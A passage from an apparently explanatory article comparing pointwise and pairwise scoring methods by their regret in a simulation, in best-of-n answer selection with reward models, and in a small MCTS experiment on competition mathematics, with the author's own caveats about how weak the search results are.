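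A simulation with 200 contexts and eight sampled actions in each shows the trade-off. The actions fall into two groups that differ in value, and most of the actions sampled in each context come from one group. The table gives the pointwise method's regret minus the pairwise method's, so positive numbers favor the pairwise method.

| Share of samples from the rarer group | No shared part | Shared part of size 0.5 | Shared part of size 2 |
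|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |

If the data contain even a few useful pairs, the pairwise method is at worst slightly worse than scoring and at best considerably better. Without any useful pairs, it fails badly. Lee and colleagues also tried a mixture of the two methods, with proportions chosen on held-out contexts. The mixture's regret was close to that of the better method in every case except the one with no useful pairs.

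The pattern was similar with real text. Simple scoring functions were used to pick the best of 1,000 answers to a prompt, as judged by each of three existing reward models. With at least 64 scored answers per training prompt, the pairwise method had lower regret under all three reward models. With 512, its regret was 10 to 24 percent lower.

The experiment most relevant to planning is also the weakest. Lee and colleagues used scoring functions to guide MCTS on competition mathematics problems. The pointwise version learned the success rates of steps in earlier searches, while the pairwise version learned only which step had the higher rate, using a Bradley–Terry loss. Both scored steps from the internal features of a 7-billion-parameter language model, with either a linear function or a small neural network.

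| Correct answers on 100 problems | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 15 | 16 |
| Small neural network | 10 | 13 |

The differences amount to one problem and three problems, and each version's search was run once. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the experiment can't show that either method guides search better. The search was also very small, with two iterations per problem.

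A larger search might favor the pointwise method more than the theory suggests. To choose between steps from the same position, a planner needs only the differences between their scores. But a search that chooses which partial solution to continue has to compare scores from different positions. The pairwise loss doesn't train those comparisons, because it doesn't depend on b(x), the part of the score that reflects how promising the whole position is.
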